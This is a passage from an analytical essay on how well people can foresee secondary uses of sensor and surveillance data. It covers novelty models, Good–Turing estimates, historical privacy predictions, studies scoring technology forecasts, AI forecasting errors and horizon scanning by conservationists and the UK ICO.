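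The part of the argument that holds up is that uses are hard to recognise. A screwdriver can be rented out as a fishing spear only where there are fish, customers and a custom of renting, and nobody could discover those by studying the screwdriver. A use of the electricity meter likewise depended on Alabama's health insurance rule, which nobody could have discovered by studying the meter. Kauffman is therefore right in practice that nobody can inspect an object and certify that a list of its uses is complete.

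Partial lists are still possible. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) tests whether language models can find a substitute for a missing tool. In one question, the task is to hammer in a nail without a hammer, and the right answer is a saucepan, listed among wrong options such as a saw and a chisel. The search is manageable because the goal is fixed and there are few options. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents repurpose tools, includes instructions for generating six uses for one part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies. The instructions exclude uses "too rare or uncommon to be practically meaningful", the ones most likely to surprise people later.

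Kinds of use may also be predictable even when individual uses are not. A screwdriver is a stiff, narrow piece of metal with a handle, so people will turn, prise, wedge and pierce things with it. This covers all of Kauffman's examples except renting it out, which people do with almost anything. People use recordings of other people to identify them, locate them, work out what they are doing and decide how to treat them, which covers nearly everything that police, insurers and armies have done with such data. Some uses can also be ruled out because they need information the sensor did not capture.

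A broad class of possible uses is harder to act on than a specific warning, but it is enough for some decisions. Strava could have known that a map of people's movements might help someone locate them, even without guessing that soldiers in Afghanistan would be the first at risk.

### An urn that gains new colours

The "adjacent possible" is Kauffman's term for the things one step away from what already exists. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) gives the example of a babbling baby, who has only a few words within reach. Each new word brings others closer. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), Tria, Loreto and colleagues turned the adjacent possible into a mathematical model that they could compare with data.

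The model starts with an urn containing N₀ balls, each a different colour. To apply it to sensor data, let each colour be a possible use and each draw be an occasion when somebody makes that use. Every turn has up to three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Put the ball back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. This represents imitation, since a use that has happened once is more likely to happen again.
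3. If nobody has drawn that colour before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand new colour. These represent the further uses that the new one makes possible.

Let D be the number of different colours drawn in the first t turns. Each first appearance adds ν + 1 unseen colours and uses up one, so the urn now holds N₀ + νD balls of colours that nobody has drawn. It holds N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls in total. The chance that the next ball is a new colour, which is also the rate at which D grows, is therefore

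dD/dt = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt)

If ν is smaller than ρ, copies of old colours pile up faster than new colours arrive. After many turns the ρt term outweighs everything else in the denominator, and the rate is roughly νD/(ρt). The solution is

D ∝ t^(ν/ρ)

With ρ = 8 and ν = 4, for example, the exponent is one half, so a hundred times as many draws produce ten times as many colours. New colours become rarer but keep appearing. If ν is larger than ρ, the number of colours eventually grows in proportion to the number of draws. If the two are equal, it grows slightly more slowly, as t/log t.

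*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) contrasts this with an older urn model by Hoppe, in which new colours appear but do not make others possible. The number of colours grows only logarithmically with the number of draws, so each tenfold increase in draws adds about the same number of new colours.

In the triggering model, someone who could see the whole urn at the start could list all N₀ of its colours. The first draw always adds new colours, so the list would immediately be out of date. It would still cover many later draws, because a colour's share of all draws tends to stabilise and colours that appear early tend to keep the largest shares. But it would miss more and more of the colours. If data uses behave this way, an owner could prepare for the common ones and still miss a rare one that does great damage.

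Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of words in books, music listening, Wikipedia edits and the tags people gave to web pages. In all four, the number of distinct items grew as a power of the total number, with exponents from 0.45 for words to 0.78 for tags. They acknowledge that random draws from a fixed set can produce the same curve if some items are much more common than others, so the match doesn't prove that new items trigger others.

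Better evidence comes from the order of events. Songs by the same artist, and Wikipedia pages that grew out of the same parent page, were more tightly bunched in the original records than in shuffled ones. To reproduce the bunching, the researchers had to add a rule to their model that makes related colours more likely to follow one another. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers could observe what people did but not what had become possible. Playing an unfamiliar album from start to finish also produces bunching.

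None of these records concerned new uses of a technology, although Tria and colleagues suggested that the model might apply to innovation. For sensor data, the model is an analogy that gives a plausible reason why lists of uses go out of date, but no values for ρ or ν.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A simpler method estimates how often new kinds of use will appear without explaining where they come from. Alan Turing devised it for codebreaking in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a researcher has records of 200 repurposings, sorted into kinds, and 30 of them are of a kind seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next is of a new kind is

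30 / 200 = 0.15, or about 15 percent

Of the 200 records, 30 are the only one of their kind. If one record were removed at random, there would be a 15 percent chance that none of the other 199 was of the same kind. If the next case comes from the same source, it should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

The estimate depends on how finely the researcher sorts the records. If they merge the kinds into broad classes, such as "police look for suspects" and "insurers set prices", and only 4 of the 200 records are then alone in their class, the estimate falls to 2 percent. Particular uses can keep surprising people even when new classes of use are rare.

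The estimate fails if the next case comes from a different source, which is what happens when techniques change. Suppose a cheap new tool appears just after the records end. Half of next year's repurposings rely on it, and 60 percent of those are of new kinds, while the other half continue at 15 percent. The true chance of a new kind is then

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375

This is two and a half times the estimate, and the 200 records contained no sign of it. Language models caused this kind of change by making it cheap to link people's anonymous posts to their names. Incentives can change just as suddenly, as they did for police in Texas after the 2022 Supreme Court ruling on abortion.

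Even with fixed rules, the estimate can be too low if each event changes what comes next. *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) notes that the order of draws generally matters in the triggering urn, but the Good–Turing method treats it as irrelevant. When a new colour is drawn, ρ copies of it are added to the urn, so it soon comes up again and no longer counts as a kind seen once. With ρ = 8 and ν = 4, the estimate settles at about three-fifths of the true chance. The method works better in a variant of the urn, discussed in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025), in which order doesn't matter. In practice, the researcher would also have no record of uses that people kept secret.

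### Unknown odds and unknown options

Someone who wonders whether police will ask a utility for meter readings next year knows what might happen but not how likely it is, which is ignorance of probabilities. Ignorance of possibilities means not having thought of the outcome at all. This was probably the position of anyone who reviewed the risks of sharing chest X-rays before anyone had tested whether the images reveal a patient's race.

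Croy finds that Collingridge uses the word "ignorance" in two senses. Sometimes he means that people cannot list every possible future state of the world, and sometimes that they cannot predict a technology's effects well enough to justify controlling it. The first is almost always true, but whether the second is true depends on the case, so treating them as the same makes prediction look more hopeless than it is.

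Forecasting can help people estimate how likely a known use is. For example, a forecaster can estimate the number of future police requests from past requests and comparisons with similar cities, then check the estimate against what happened. But someone has to think of a use before anyone can forecast how likely it is.

A forecaster can at least leave room for the unknown. Suppose they think there is a 60 percent chance that the next new use of a data set will come from police and a 40 percent chance that it will come from insurers, which leaves no chance of any other source. If a Good–Turing estimate suggests a 15 percent chance of a source not seen before, the forecaster can scale the original figures down to 51 and 34 percent. This makes the forecast more realistic, but the owner of the data still has no idea what the unknown source might be.

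To reduce ignorance of possibilities, somebody has to imagine a use or try it out. Andrews distinguishes foresight, which explores several plausible futures so that people can prepare for them, from prediction, which identifies the most likely future, and forecasting, which adds a date. Experiments can also reveal possible uses, as the Karlsruhe Wi-Fi study did. Once somebody has shown that a use is possible, forecasters can estimate how likely it is.

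In Sacramento, people already knew what could happen but not how likely it was. A good forecast might have helped those households if anyone had acted on it, but it could not have helped the hospital patients because nobody knew of the possibility in their case.

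## How early predictions about sensing and data turned out

People have been making predictions about recording devices for well over a century, and some are specific enough to check. Predictions like these can go wrong in three ways. Sometimes nobody foresees a use, as seems to have happened with inferring race from chest X-rays. Sometimes a person foresees the use but others ignore the warning, as most of the engineers Hart consulted about electricity monitoring did. Better forecasting would not have helped there, because Hart's forecast was already good. And sometimes people foresee the harm but expect it from the wrong technology.

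### The instant camera, 1890

In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a portable camera simple enough for amateurs. The Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis warned in *The Right to Privacy* (1890) that cameras and gossip columns were exposing people's private lives.

Warren and Brandeis reasoned that photographers had until then usually needed their subjects to sit for a picture, and that a sitter could rely on the law of contract or trust if the photographer misused it. But someone photographed by a stranger in the street had no such agreement. Warren and Brandeis therefore wanted judges to recognise a general right to privacy. They predicted that the question "must soon come before our courts", which Time's *Law Schools* later called a prophecy.

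The question reached New York's highest court in 1902, after a flour company used a young woman's portrait in its advertisements without asking her. The court ruled against her. After a public outcry, the state legislature banned the use of people's pictures in advertising without their consent the next year. Georgia's supreme court recognised a right to privacy in 1905. According to NC Press' *Media Law Handbook*, most legal scholars trace the ideas behind modern privacy rights to the 1890 article.

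The prediction was right, and people acted on it, but it was not very daring, because the cameras were already on sale and the lawyers were forecasting a legal dispute rather than a new use. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Louis Brandeis Co-Authors Pioneering Article, “The Right to Privacy”* points out that their idea of privacy was much narrower than today's and centred on photographs and gossip.

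In 1928 Brandeis, by then a Supreme Court justice, looked further ahead in his dissent from a ruling that let federal agents tap telephones without a warrant. He suggested that governments might one day be able to produce private papers in court without taking them out of the drawer, which is a fair description of an email search. The court abandoned the ruling in 1967.

### A payment system for the secret police, 1971

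In late October 1971, a group of academics and technologists met at Georgetown University, according to Gizmodo's *1970s Researchers Predicted Debit Cards Would Be Great*. They had to imagine they were advising the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, and design a system to watch every citizen and visitor in the country without being too obvious.

After two days, the group settled on electronic payments. A shop would put the customer's card into a terminal, which would contact the bank and move the money. Nobody had yet built such a system on a large scale. Paul Armer, who had run the RAND Corporation's computer science department, described the result in the September 1975 issue of *Computers and People*. A long extract appears in Economic Sociology's *Surveillance Capitalism and Cashless Society* (2024).

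Armer explained that if every purchase over $10 went through an electronic payment system immediately, the bank's computer would hold a record of much of a person's life, including where they were each time they paid. How much the system revealed would depend on the share of payments it recorded, how centrally it stored them and how fast the information moved. Keeping cash as an option would not be enough to protect privacy, because if people hardly ever used it, anyone who withdrew some for a private purchase would stand out.

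The group started with a use and had only to compare ways of achieving it, which is easier than starting with a device and trying to list its uses. Kauffman's endless list of uses for a screwdriver matters little to someone who already wants to open a tin of paint.

Armer feared that the system's operators would be unable to resist pressure from governments, though he did not expect bankers themselves to spy on their customers. In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not protect the records a bank keeps about its customers, and in 1978 Congress passed a law setting out procedures that federal agencies must follow to get them. In 2006 the *New York Times* revealed that, since shortly after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury had been using subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. These records mostly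 concerned transfers between banks rather than card purchases, but a payment network was still handing data to a government under legal pressure, much as Armer had feared.

The exercise correctly identified a technology, a use and a weak point decades in advance. Legislators took some precautions, but card payments spread because they were convenient, and Armer had also given convenience as a reason people would use them.

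### Molecule detectors and mobile phones, 2008–2009

Christine Peterson, who headed the Foresight Nanotech Institute, a think tank, expected the next threat to privacy to come from chemical sensors. Route Fifty's *Privacy and sensor networks* (2008) reports her warning to a software conference that July. She said industry was close to making sensors that could detect a single molecule and would be cheap enough to scatter over an area and link into a network.

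Peterson's own account, in *Civil nanotechnology open source sensing in Seed magazine*, dates the start of this to 2009. She thought the sensors could greatly reduce pollution, but that fears about privacy would get in the way. A network built to detect toxic waste might also detect recreational drugs. She proposed building devices that could detect only the materials of concern, using open designs that outsiders could inspect.

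The institute set up the Open Source Sensing Initiative to develop standards for such devices. In Collingridge's terms, it was trying to act while control was still easy. On its website, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Source Sensing Initiative*, it warned of "a short window of opportunity". Brad Templeton, who chaired EFF, was less confident, saying in CIOL's *Open Source Sensing Initiative launched* that no easy solution stood out. In a 2010 talk, Peterson addressed the tension in applying openness to surveillance by separating the equipment from the data. For example, the public should be able to inspect a voting machine's software but not see how John Smith voted.

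Predictions that networks of single-molecule sensors would become common on city streets were clearly wrong about the technology. Foresight Institute acknowledged in *Smartphone projects foster discussion of ubiquitous surveillance* that smartphone data-gathering projects were bringing on the conflict between privacy and mass data collection sooner than people had perhaps expected. There is also little sign that manufacturers adopted the initiative's standards.

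The warning could still have been useful. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. A company that had followed Peterson's advice to record only what it needed would have been better prepared for smartphones too, even though her advice was about molecules.

Katie Shilton, then a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, correctly singled out the mobile phone in her 2009 article *Four Billion Little Brothers?*, which warned that phones could become an extremely widespread tool of surveillance. This required no technical breakthrough or new network, because billions of people already carried phones, many of which had a microphone, a camera and some means of finding their location. She worked with a group that used phones for welcome purposes, such as estimating people's exposure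 to pollution on their daily journeys, and could see that the same recordings would reveal where they went. She wanted developers to give people control over the data their phones collected.

Phone makers did later add screens asking users for permission, although the PRIVA-SEE experiment suggests that people grant it without realising how much an app can infer. Regulators took longer. In January 2024, more than 14 years after Shilton's warning was published, the FTC announced its first ban on a data broker selling sensitive location data. The broker, X-Mode Social, had collected some of the data through phone apps.

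### Why remembered predictions mislead

These examples make prediction look easier than it is. People still write about the 1971 exercise because debit cards caught on, and hardly anyone would remember it if the group had chosen a network of hidden microphones instead.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works rely on a few examples. Proponents cite old forecasts that look prescient and skeptics cite ones that failed badly, but these examples don't show how often forecasters are right. Fame is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Futurist predictions* (Luu), an informal review of well-known futurists, rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3 percent accurate.

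Vague wording makes the bias worse, because a generous reader can later find an event that fits. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet could fit that description, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who gave each a 50 percent chance, but a bad one for someone who gave each 90 percent.

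A fairer test is to collect many old forecasts before knowing which came true, then check them all by the same rule.

### Scoring forecasts in bulk

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

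A forecast counted as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between making the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14 percent of those looking further ahead did.

Fye and colleagues examined nine features of the forecasts, and only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert panels were best at predicting whether it would happen. A larger 2012 study of 1,055 forecasts also found that short-term forecasts and those based on numerical trends were more accurate.

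In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, who had worked on both projects, looked only at forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins extracted 769 from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could verify 435. By the same 30 percent rule, about 35 percent were successful overall, and 47 of the 128 about technology were successful. Accuracy did not fall as the time span grew. It was 34 percent for ten-year forecasts and 36 percent for those of more than 20 years.

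In this sample, 48 percent of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16 percent of those from experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, and the success rate of forecasts based on numerical trends ranged from 20 percent in a UN report on agriculture to 68 percent in a NASA report. The gap between the methods may therefore be due as much to the documents and subjects in the sample as to the methods themselves.

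Mullins reported that every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing. Muehlhauser, whose organisation had commissioned the work, was not convinced by how these studies modelled such guessing. Without a good baseline, it is hard to tell skilled forecasters from people who made easy forecasts.

### Devices are easier to predict than uses

The most encouraging result for sensors comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, by Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts for around 2020 from the work of five writers, one of whom had put his in a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, with at least four judging each one. The judges gave a score of 1 if anyone in a technologically developed country had fully tested a working system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally, and they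 could also give partial credit.

The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensing and collecting information scored 0.95, while those about weapons fired at visible targets scored only 0.50. Kott and Perconti noticed a similar pattern in an older evaluation. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright reported on a panel that had rated 100 forecasts made in 1967 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were right. Albright attributed this to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

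The score of 0.76 can't be compared directly with the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found for long-term forecasts, because the two studies used different rules. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a device for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti's judges would count the prediction as correct because the device existed by the deadline. Under the 30 percent rule, the prediction would fail because the device did not appear between about 2013 and 2027. Somebody worried about privacy would hardly call it a success either, since the device arrived 15 years early.

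Kott and Perconti also left out the writers' forecasts about how armies would fight, because they wanted to study technology alone. The sensing forecasts in their list are about equipment, such as palm-sized drones that send back pictures and radar that can see through walls. The 0.95 is therefore good evidence that people can predict sensors, but it is not evidence about whether they can predict secondary uses. A forecaster who knew that soldiers would carry networked cameras would not necessarily have guessed that their jogging apps would reveal their bases.

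Kott and Perconti checked whether the predicted technologies arrived, but did not count new technologies that nobody had predicted. They call this gap perhaps "far more profound" than the study's other limitations. A forecaster could score perfectly on their measure by making one safe prediction and missing everything else.

Two studies from other fields did count the misses. In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) revisited predictions that a panel had made in 2001 about Alzheimer's and heart disease. In 2017, a new panel judged 15 of the 17 predictions close to correct or at least in the right direction. The first panel had also failed to predict three breakthroughs.

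Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the "breakthrough technologies" chosen by *MIT Technology Review*. Funk identified 12 technologies that had reached annual sales of more than $10 billion, and the magazine had chosen only four of them. A hit rate, the share of predictions that succeed, would not count the eight the magazine missed. Sales are a rough measure of importance, though, because a technology can transform surveillance without making much money.

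Nobody seems to have scored a large set of predictions about secondary uses of sensor data in this way. The closest work includes later reviews of horizon scans and comparisons of developers' expectations with recorded harms.

### Forecasts of AI

New software can draw new conclusions from old recordings, so predicting how stored data will be used partly means predicting progress in AI. Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

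Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

The largest error concerned unsolved mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve an open problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

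Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he had often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also underestimated early gains on tests. When scores grow by a constant multiple, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, but he had treated it as a gain of two points.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over programming and then rapidly surpassing humans. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its creators, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later revised this estimate to about 75 percent. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have a large effect on employment or economic output by now.

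Todd's examples are not independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so a long list of misses may reflect a single mistake. Fye and colleagues, by contrast, found that older technology forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so moving the date of every new forecast earlier would be unwise.

The tests Todd discusses measure skills such as mathematics and programming, not the ability to recognise a person from a Wi-Fi signal. But faster progress in AI can shorten the time before somebody extracts what a recording already contains. An organisation that plans to keep recordings for 30 years because no software can interpret them yet is relying on the kind of forecast that AI researchers got wrong by about 28 years in mathematics.

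## Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. It is meant to supply possibilities for forecasters to assess.

Conservationists took up horizon scanning after the environmental costs of biofuels surprised them. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible costs, which became apparent only much later. They thought someone could have seen the problem coming by looking for it. Bill Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, has led a scan every year since 2009.

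People often use the term "horizon scanning" loosely. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper about invasive species, distinguishes it from "environmental scanning", which gathers information about the near term. The paper also excludes surveys that ask people to name the hot topics in their field, since those mostly collect worries that everyone already has.

### From weak signal to shortlist

The organisers first decide which subject and region to cover, how far ahead to look and who the results are for. Sutherland's 2026 scan covered issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years.

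Participants then look for weak signals (early, ambiguous signs of a possible change) by reading papers, going to conferences and asking colleagues. The early study that told six people apart by their effect on Wi-Fi was a weak signal, because at the time it could have led to a surveillance technique or to nothing. Each participant writes up two to five issues and sends them to the organisers, who remove the names and circulate the full list.

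Participants privately score the issues for novelty, plausibility and likely impact. The organisers keep the highest-scoring issues and ask each participant to investigate a few that someone else proposed, preferably outside their own speciality, so that they have fewer preconceptions. The group then meets to discuss the evidence, privately scores the issues again and publishes the highest-scoring ones. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), 26 participants started with 96 issues, discussed 35 and chose 15.

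Participants in horizon scans tend to drift towards issues that are important but familiar. To counter this, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, asked 38 experts to score each issue out of 1,000 and to say whether they had already heard of it. The experts cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. Kemp and colleagues published the 20 unranked, because small differences in score would have looked more precise than they were.

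Horizon scanning works better with specific issues than with broad questions, because people can respond to a specific issue and are less likely to have heard of it already. Sutherland and Ockendon give the example of invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic.

### Why experts score in private

This procedure is a version of the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s. Experts give their judgements anonymously, learn what the rest of the group thinks and then judge again.

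Anonymity lets a junior researcher give a famous professor's idea a low score without either knowing who the other is. In the second round, people can use what they learned in the discussion, and because this round is also private, they can change their minds without admitting it to the group. Anonymity protects them only partly when the group meets in person, since a confident speaker can still sway the whole group.

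A panel still has to combine its anonymous scores, and the usual methods can discard an issue that only a few people understand. Suppose a panel of seven scores each of three issues out of 100 and can discuss only two.

| Issue | Seven private scores | Mean | Median | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drones film gardens | 50, 55, 60, 60, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Smart speakers record visitors | 40, 45, 50, 50, 50, 55, 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
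| Routers recognise people by their walk | 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 90, 95 | 40 | 20 | 85 |

The panel would drop the routers, although two people gave them the highest scores of any item. Those two may be radio engineers who have read the relevant paper, or they may be wrong. The mean score of 40 does not show this disagreement, and nobody gave a score near it.

Sutherland and Ockendon switched from means to medians to reduce bias. Using the median, or middle score, prevents one enthusiast from pushing a pet issue up the list, but it also hides the views of a well-informed minority. For example, the routers' median would be 20 whether the two high scores were both 35 or both 100.

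A simple remedy is to discuss any issue with a wide gap between its scores, whatever its average. If the two engineers persuaded three colleagues during the discussion to raise their scores to 70, and the other two stayed at 10 and 15, the mean would rise to 60 and the median to 70. The drawback is that some issues are disputed because they are silly, and discussing them takes up workshop time.

### A privacy regulator's scans

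The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, scans for technologies that may affect privacy. For the ICO's *Tech Horizons Report* (2022), staff narrowed 65 technologies to 11 by scoring them on factors such as how many people each would affect, how sensitive the data were, how mature the technology was and whether it might harm vulnerable groups. They gave one, neurotechnology, its own report, and examined four in depth using expert interviews, workshops and short scenarios.

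Later editions started with a "scan of scans", in which staff compiled a list of technologies from other organisations' recent foresight reports. The table draws on the 2022 report and the ICO's *Tech Horizons Report 2024* (2024) and *Tech horizons report 2025* (2025). The size of the last longlist comes from the ICO's *Annex our methodology*.

| Edition | Longlist | Technologies chosen |
|---|---|---|
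| 2022 | 65 | Consumer health devices, internet-connected objects, virtual and augmented reality, decentralised finance |
| 2024 | More than 90 | Genomics, virtual worlds, neurotechnology, quantum computing, commercial drones, personalised AI, next-generation search, central bank digital currencies |
| 2025 | More than 50 | Connected transport, quantum sensing and imaging, digital healthcare, synthetic media |

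A scan of scans, which reviews existing horizon scans, is quick and broad, but it can find only what another scanner has already written down. If those scanners also read one another, many of them can seem to have identified a technology independently when they all took it from the same source.

The 2022 edition covered secondary uses. It warned that data from smart homes and offices might be used for employee performance reviews, tenant surveillance, property valuations or marketing, and that when an appliance switches on and off could suggest where people are. Hart had made the point about appliances in 1989, but it may still have been new to the British companies the ICO was writing for.

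In a more inventive fictional scenario from the ICO's 2024 edition, the parents of a talented ten-year-old athlete share her genome with a firm that plans her training. Five years later, the firm uses a new algorithm on the same data to predict that she has a raised risk of depression. Her brother is unhappy too, because her genome reveals a lot about him, although he never shared any data himself.

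Generative AI was the clearest misjudgement. The ICO shortlisted it in 2022 but placed it among six technologies with a "less immediate impact", in a report published two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024 the ICO wrote that "few could have foreseen the sheer speed and breadth" of what followed. That is fair about the speed, which most AI forecasters also underestimated. But ICO staff had noticed the technology and had written that it could gather public information from the internet for purposes nobody originally intended. They ranked it too low, partly because they thought its privacy problems were much like those of other AI systems.

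Four of the six technologies the ICO set aside came back in some form in later editions: generative AI, quantum computing, connected vehicles and synthetic media. The other two were digital identity and software that infers people's moods. This suggests the shortlist was sensible, although the ICO chose all the lists itself. In 2026 it also published a separate report on AI agents.

Nobody can work out a success rate from these reports. The ICO's *Updates on previous technologies* describes the guidance and projects that followed its earlier choices, but does not assess the choices themselves. It has no entry for decentralised finance, next-generation search or central bank digital currencies.

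### Ten years after the first conservation scan

In its first scan, in 2009, Sutherland's group picked 15 little-known topics that might greatly affect the world's biodiversity. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) followed each topic through a decade of scientific papers and news coverage. They judged that five topics had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. The five with widespread effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensing to collect environmental data.

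Eleven of the 15 topics, or 73 percent, had at least moderate effects. Sutherland and Ockendon say almost all of the topics had grown in importance, which is a little generous, and name changes in denitrifying bacteria as an exception.

The panel raised issues that many conservation organisations did not know about. In a 2010 survey of these organisations, 77 percent had not heard of microplastics as an issue, and 31 percent had not heard of using mobile sensing in conservation. Kemp and colleagues credit the conservation scans with identifying microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing of invasive species about six years before the public noticed them. The scans are also cheap, with a budget of £9,000 a year.

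This is encouraging, but Sutherland's group was reviewing its own work. As in many reviews of forecasts, it did not count the issues the panel had missed, and it had nothing to compare the list with. One easy test would be to follow the issues that the panel considered and rejected. If those had grown just as much, the scoring would not have helped the panel choose issues that were more likely to grow.

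Even if horizon scans have a good record in conservation, they might not do as well with sensing. Any laboratory can look for microplastics, but an organisation can keep a new use of data secret. The Census Bureau's release of names to the Secret Service went unreported in the news for 64 years, so a review based on publications would have counted a warning about it as a failure. Microplastics were also already accumulating in 2009, so the panel only had to notice them, whereas many secondary uses of data depend on decisions that nobody has made yet.

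Of the conservation panel's topics, the closest to sensing was the use of phones to collect environmental data. In the same year, Katie Shilton warned that phones could become a tool of surveillance. The panel's topic counts as a success because phones became important to conservation, but that doesn't show whether anyone on the panel foresaw what else people would do with them.

Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that the researchers behind the 2026 scan value scanning less for prediction than for preparing people before change becomes costly. This is reasonable, but the claim that scans prepare people also needs evidence. Sutherland and colleagues found that the 12 organisations they surveyed had become more aware of most of the topics and more involved in them. But microplastics were world news by then, so much of this would probably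 have happened without a scan.

### Finding the technology but not the use

Horizon scans are usually organised by technology, which can hide the developments that matter most for stored data. In 2022 the ICO left out connectivity technologies such as 5G and products with a single narrow use. A Wi-Fi router that doubles as a motion sensor is hard to place under those rules. In later editions, the ICO preferred technologies that had changed significantly in the previous 18 months. An electricity meter or a chest X-ray would rank low by that standard, even if a new algorithm or a new owner had just made the data already collected far more revealing.

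A horizon scan can also include a technology but omit most of its uses. The ICO's *Quantum sensing and imaging in healthcare* mentions defence and transport but examines only healthcare and medical research, which is one of the British government's priorities for quantum investment. Another ICO report on quantum technologies did consider law enforcement.

Connected cars are a similar case. In 2022 the ICO was interested in whether companies would pass drivers' data to third parties to settle who was liable for an accident. The American case against General Motors was about selling driving data, which can affect the price of insurance. ICO staff had identified the right kind of data and the risk of passing it on, but not its use in pricing insurance.

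The ICO tries to imagine a device's indirect effects, under the motto "don't predict the car, but the traffic jam". This is hard. In a 2020 scan, before the Covid-19 pandemic, South African conservationists flagged the risk of diseases that spread from animals to people. In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, they acknowledge that they had not considered how such a pandemic might affect conservation.

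Horizon scanners sometimes notice a use of a technology only after it has begun. Kemp and colleagues listed the regulation of DNA databases among the issues most relevant within five years, and cited the FBI's comparison of crime-scene DNA with a consumer database of more than two million profiles. When they published this in 2020, police had already caught the Golden State Killer through a genealogy website. The warning was useful to legislators, but it mostly described an existing practice.

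### Who is in the room

A panel can propose only what its members have come across. After ten years, Sutherland and Ockendon were still struggling to find people with a good grasp of new technologies, which a scan of sensing would need to cover in large part.

Expertise also affects what people see in a signal. Sutherland and colleagues included low-power AI chips and very small machine-learning models in their 2026 list because these could transform wildlife monitoring. A panel of civil-liberties lawyers might have associated the same chips with cameras that recognise people.

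Horizon scanning can be biased before anyone chooses the panel. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, a paper on scanning for pollution risks, points out that scientific discussion favours subjects that are easy to fund and publish, and the concerns of countries that can afford research. A panel that searches mainly through journals will favour the same subjects and concerns.

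Changing the panel seems to change the results, though it is hard to say by how much. The 2017 bioengineering scan had 27 participants, all from the United Kingdom and the United States. Kemp and colleagues recruited 38 from 13 countries and produced a substantially different list. They also improved the method, broadened the definition of bioengineering, and had three more years of research to draw on, so the panel's diversity was only one of several possible causes.

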